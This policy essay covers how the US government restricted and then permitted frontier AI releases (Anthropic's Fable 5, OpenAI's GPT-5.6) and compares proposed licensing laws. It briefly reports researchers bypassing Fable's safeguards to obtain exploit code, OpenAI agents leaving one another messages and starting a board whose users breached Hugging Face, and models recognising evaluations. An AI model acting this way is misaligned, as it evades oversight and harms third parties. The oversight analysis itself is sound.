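The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to point out several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit, even the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

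If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get. But this is a company's account of its own product, and the government may have worried less about these flaws than about what else the same method could unlock. Officials said little in public. The German broadcaster DW links their concern to models that find weaknesses in software, which foreign militaries and intelligence services could exploit. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

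Before Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic trained a new filter and accepted conditions. The filter blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. DW, citing a letter by Lutnick, reports that Anthropic must look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, and report malicious activity. Commerce can bring the restrictions back if Anthropic breaks its commitments or if circumstances change. The arrangement is in effect a licence, because the permission comes with conditions and Commerce can withdraw it.

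### The delay to GPT-5.6

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices wanted OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a few government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview the next day. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), the administration was to approve customers case by case, but its criteria were unclear. It reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to find any threats before criminals and hostile governments got access.

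The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had the "green light", and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. A White House official objected to that phrase in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying "No such permission is required or granted". The official is formally right, because OpenAI had agreed to wait. But it agreed less than two weeks after Commerce had forced a rival's best models off the market, so it had good reason to think that refusing would hurt its business. Anthropic wrote that Mythos returned to some American organisations after the government's "approval".

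The June order's tests and voluntary arrangement were not due until 1 August, after both episodes had ended. On 8 July, the day before the public launch, one of OpenAI's agents started a new message board, whose users broke into Hugging Face three days later. The government was worried about the right ability but was looking for it only in the product being launched.

### A standard nobody knew

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the June order, though nominally voluntary, set up compulsory licensing. (He notes that the essay does not represent OpenAI's views.) His main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knew what a licence required. He expected officials to refuse every general release until they had a standard, and doubted that they could write a good one soon. For example, they had hired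 a new head of CAISI with experience at two leading AI companies and fired him within days.

Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, makes a similar complaint for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He calls the arrangement a "licensing system in disguise" and thinks it is worse than an open one. He dislikes the FDA's approval process, but the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, under powers Congress has defined. Anthropic, by contrast, had to negotiate in private, and the public learned about the supposed danger from the press.

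Ball's prediction soon proved wrong, since both companies' models were on general release by 9 July. The process was still flawed, because the releases revealed as little about the standard as the restrictions had. Londoño is less convincing when he concludes that companies which avoid the voluntary tests will face retaliation. Anthropic says it spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, but Commerce acted anyway. Other companies might conclude that cooperating would not protect them either.

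Anthropic has since begun drafting a standard for such cases with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a way round a model's safeguards on four points:

1. How far the user gets beyond what existing tools can do.
2. How many different kinds of attack it helps with.
3. How little work it takes to turn the result into an attack.
4. How easily other people could find the method.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score low on at least the first two. A scale like this would help a company and an official find exactly where they disagree. But the first score depends on what other tools can do, and those tools keep improving. A method that would be alarming today could score low next year only because other models had caught up, even though the attacks would do just as much damage.

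Both critics think the government should do something. Ball considers the danger serious, and Londoño wants Congress to pass clear rules that apply only to significant risks and limit what regulators can do. The companies asked for something similar. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI accepted the delay as a short-term step towards a "repeatable process" but did not want it to become the default.

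### How three proposals divide the decision

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that the bill would make NSA reviews compulsory. Anthropic has privately shown members of Congress a draft bill that leaves the final decision to a judge, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) by the law firm Baker Botts. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November policy paper that names neither its author nor the organisation behind it, would have the government define hazard levels and station examiners inside the companies.

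| | Who decides | What matters | Who has to show it | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice in June 2026 | Commerce Department and White House | No published standard | The developer | The model stays restricted |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | The NSA finds problems and the developer fixes them | The developer can release the model |
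| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | A foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | The government | The model stays available |
| November framework | Federal agencies set the levels and examiners check them | Whether the safeguards match the hazard level | Examiners, who have full access | Not specified |

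The American AI Security Act closely resembles the 1938 drug law, under which a company could sell a drug if the FDA had not objected in time. The NSA would have 30 days and could take another 30, for a total of 60, the same as the FDA initially had. Frances Kelsey avoided that deadline by returning the thalidomide application as incomplete. The NSA could do the same if the detailed rules, which the Commerce Department would write, let the NSA decide when a developer had supplied enough information.

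The bill also requires a review when a developer substantially modifies a model already in use. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November. If each update counted as substantial, a 60-day review could take up most of the time before the next version was ready, though a developer could reduce the delay by submitting a model while preparing its launch. Ball points out that developers earn back a large share of a model's cost in its first few months on sale, so the definition of "substantial" may matter to them as much as the deadline.

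Anthropic's draft is closer to American drug law before 1938, when officials who wanted a product off the market had to go to court. Unlike drug makers in 1937, developers would have to test their models for serious risks and publish safety plans. Outside evaluators would review them regularly and would have 72 hours to tell Commerce about any imminent danger from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Under such a law, Commerce could not have shut down Fable with a letter, and it would probably have lost in court if Anthropic is right about the Amazon report.

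The draft would require more certainty from the government than Anthropic has required of itself. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous. To block a model, the government would have to prove that the danger was foreseeable and near. The difference is partly justified, because a ban is far more burdensome than a filter. But tests for biological weapons risk now often end in uncertainty, and under the draft that uncertainty would favour the developer. Allowing the government to require better filters on weaker evidence would fill part of this gap.

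Baker Botts observes that no incident disclosed so far has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The absence of such an incident might make a judge reluctant to call such harm foreseeable, but it doesn't rule out meeting the test, which concerns future harm.

### What should happen when time runs out

Suppose the NSA has not finished after 60 days. Let *p* be the chance that the model has a danger which finishing the review would reveal, *H* the harm that would follow from releasing such a model, and *D* the cost of holding the model back until the review ends. Holding it back is worthwhile if

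*pH* > *D*.

If the extra delay would cost the developer and its customers $3 billion, to take an invented figure, the answer depends heavily on the size of the harm:

| Harm if a dangerous model is released | Chance of danger that justifies waiting |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | None, since waiting always costs more |
| $30 billion | More than 10% |
| $300 billion | More than 1% |
| $3 trillion | More than 0.1% |

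A model whose review overruns is also more likely than average to be dangerous, because straightforward cases finish early. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that reviews overrun for half of the dangerous models and a tenth of the others. Reviews would then overrun for 10 dangerous models and 98 harmless ones, so about 9% of the models with unfinished reviews would be dangerous, compared with 2% of all models. A rule that releases a model when time runs out would release the models that most need further review.

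One advantage of the rule is that it gives the NSA a reason to hurry. If models stayed restricted until the NSA finished, the agency would lose nothing by being slow, and a developer could wait indefinitely. But a hurried agency makes mistakes. Drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline had more safety problems later, and the NSA might issue careless recommendations on day 59 to avoid losing control of a model.

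The delay to GPT-5.6 suggests a compromise. If a review overran, the developer could release the model to a limited group of users until the review ended, so that people who defend computer systems could start repairing flaws. This would reduce *D* without exposing everyone to the danger. Ball objects to long periods of limited access because they give the most powerful technology to organisations that are already powerful. He also thinks developers need many ordinary users to find out whether their safeguards work. Both are good reasons to limit the extra time, perhaps while requiring the NSA to explain in writing what it still has to check.

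### Hazard levels for AI

The November framework is most useful on the standard. Within six months, federal agencies and the Department of Energy's national laboratories would publish a scale of AI hazards and the safeguards each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test it against real incidents. The paper cites the DOE's categories for nuclear facilities and the CDC's biosafety levels as models for the scale.

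The DOE categorizes a nuclear facility by its material, regardless of safeguards, while a laboratory's biosafety level also depends on the planned work. If the AI scale followed the DOE's approach, Fable and Mythos would be at the same level because they share the same underlying model. An examiner would then ask whether each version's safeguards were good enough for that level. That is more useful than asking whether somebody had found one way around Fable's filters, since Anthropic suspects that no company can yet make a model completely resistant to such workarounds.

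However, an AI scale would rest on weaker evidence than either precedent, because it would depend on tests that models sometimes recognise as tests and that often give ambiguous results. Six months is also very short for a scale that is supposed to last. OpenAI put two models in its highest category for hacking within two months, and a government scale could run out of levels just as quickly unless the agencies were required to revise it.

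The framework's examiners would work inside the companies while models were still in development, as bank examiners do at large banks and NRC inspectors do at nuclear plants. They would have full access to facilities and models, so they could examine training and internal use, which a review before release would miss. OpenAI's agents were already leaving one another messages on an earlier board during training in May, and an examiner there might have recognized the significance of this when OpenAI's managers did not.

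The paper is much vaguer about what happens when an examiner finds a problem. It gives no deadline for a decision and does not explain how an examiner could make a company delay a model. The penalties it describes are for companies that conceal risks or ignore warnings, and they appear in a part about military and intelligence uses. The American AI Security Act has a deadline and a decision-maker but no scale of hazards, so the two would complement each other fairly well.

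### An industry body or an aviation agency

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body. The closest precedent is the institute that American nuclear companies set up after Three Mile Island. The institute could draw on engineers who knew how plants worked, but the NRC also backed it and could close a plant that ignored its advice. An AI body without such a regulator would depend on companies accepting unfavorable findings about their own models. Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause, which shows how hard that is when competitors keep going.

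Dario Amodei of Anthropic favours an AI agency modelled on aviation regulation. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that a new type of aircraft is safe, and the aircraft cannot carry passengers until the regulator certifies it. An AI agency with the same powers would put the burden of proof on the developer, which is nearly the reverse of what his company's draft bill would do.

Even in aviation, which is very safe, a regulator can miss dangers in an upgrade. Boeing got the 737 MAX certified as a modified version of an aircraft from the 1960s, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) left much of the checking to Boeing employees. New flight-control software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. An AI regulator would have at least as much trouble as the FAA in matching the companies' expertise, and new versions would arrive every few months.

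### Capture and political misuse

Londoño expects any agency that approves AI models to end up serving the largest companies. Rules can protect these companies by making it too expensive for others to compete. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, on which its bill builds, is meant to avoid this. According to Baker Botts, it covers only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The research budget test can also cover a rich new company that has not sold much yet, which California's law can miss.

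Capture can also happen while the law is being written. Anthropic's draft contains a rule that would make its products hard to withdraw, which would benefit the company directly. That doesn't make the rule wrong, and the events of June gave Anthropic a legitimate reason to want it. But legislators should get the evidence for the $1 billion line from someone it wouldn't protect.

The NSA has a different conflict of interest. Gottheimer argues that only the government has the capacity and security clearances for this work. The NSA probably knows more about hacking than any civilian agency, but it also uses software flaws to spy on other countries, so it may not want the public to have a model that finds them. Congress removed a similar conflict when it took reactor licensing away from the Atomic Energy Commission, and it could likewise let the NSA test AI models but give the decision to someone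 else.

Critics also fear that a government would use its power over releases to punish companies it dislikes. The Fable episode gives this fear some support. Anthropic says OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find the flaws described in the Amazon report, but GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. Politics is only one possible explanation, since the report was about Fable and officials may simply have acted on the information they had.

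Whatever the motive, Commerce did not need a licensing law to act against Anthropic. Londoño himself notes that the White House can use export controls, or declare a company a risk to the supply chain, whenever it has a grievance. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal should make such misuse harder, but it also has to close the older routes, or officials would gain another way to block a model. Anthropic's draft does this by barring every agency except Commerce from suspending a model. Still, the FDA's changing demands for evidence on covid vaccines show that published procedures are not a complete protection.

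### Free speech and the scope of a licence

People use AI models to write and to find information, so a rule about which models may exist can affect what people can say or read. American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. The Court still allowed some review of this kind, but the censor had to go to court quickly and prove that the film was unlawful, and any ban before the judge's decision had to be brief.

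If courts applied that standard to AI, Anthropic's draft would probably pass and the June directive could well fail. The American AI Security Act would fall between the two because it sets a short deadline but lets the NSA delay a release without first persuading a judge.

It is uncertain whether courts would apply free-speech protections to AI licensing. The best precedent for critics of licensing is the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician whom the government used export controls to stop from publishing an encryption program in the 1990s. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the program's source code was speech and that the licensing rule was unconstitutional. But the court then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the ruling, and the government relaxed its rules before there was another decision. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that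 unlocked DVDs. It accepted that code could be speech, but found that the order was aimed at what the program did.

A capability trigger fits the DVD ruling better than the encryption one. Programmers read source code to learn from one another, but nobody can read a model's weights for ideas. A rule based on whether a model can break into a power grid also has nothing to do with the opinions the model expresses. The argument would be much weaker if the standard were something like "alignment" with American interests, which could include a model's politics. The November framework sensibly limits its examiners to national security and excludes content moderation.

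A narrow list of dangers helps with the constitutional problem, but governments may lengthen the list later. American drug regulation began with safety and added a requirement of effectiveness in 1962. Biosafety is more encouraging, because NIH removed most of its restrictions on gene-splicing within a few years. An AI law could require the regulator to review the list every two years and publish its reasons for keeping each danger.

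### Other mechanisms and the state of the bills

Some proposals would not require a decision before release. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require independent audits and public reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Audits would give plaintiffs and regulators evidence, but would not by themselves stop a dangerous model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft under negotiation in the Senate in September that combined a power to block models with a duty of care. The duty of care would let courts decide afterwards whether a company had been careful enough. This would add liability to advance review, as Shavell recommended where neither is sufficient alone.

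On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom of California released recommendations for minimum state standards, independent testing throughout a model's life, and emergency shutdown orders. Random Lengths News reports that they also include a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Such a cap would restrict a kind of work rather than particular models. Like the federal ban on certain biology experiments, it would apply before anyone knew what the work would produce.

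Industry prefers one federal law. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londoño (2026) argues that a federal framework will help only if it replaces the states' rules, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. Representative Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, accepts federal standards only as a minimum that states can exceed. The FRONTIER Act originally barred states from adding new duties in the areas it covers. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of changes that would let stricter state laws stand, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that the revised text had not appeared.

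Neither chamber had passed any of these bills by late November. The American AI Security Act was before two House committees and the Kill Switch Act before a third, while Anthropic's bill remained a private draft. Lieu wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when all unfinished bills lapse.

Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump can veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told reporters he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Until they do, the June order and the government's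 existing powers remain the main federal means of holding back a model.
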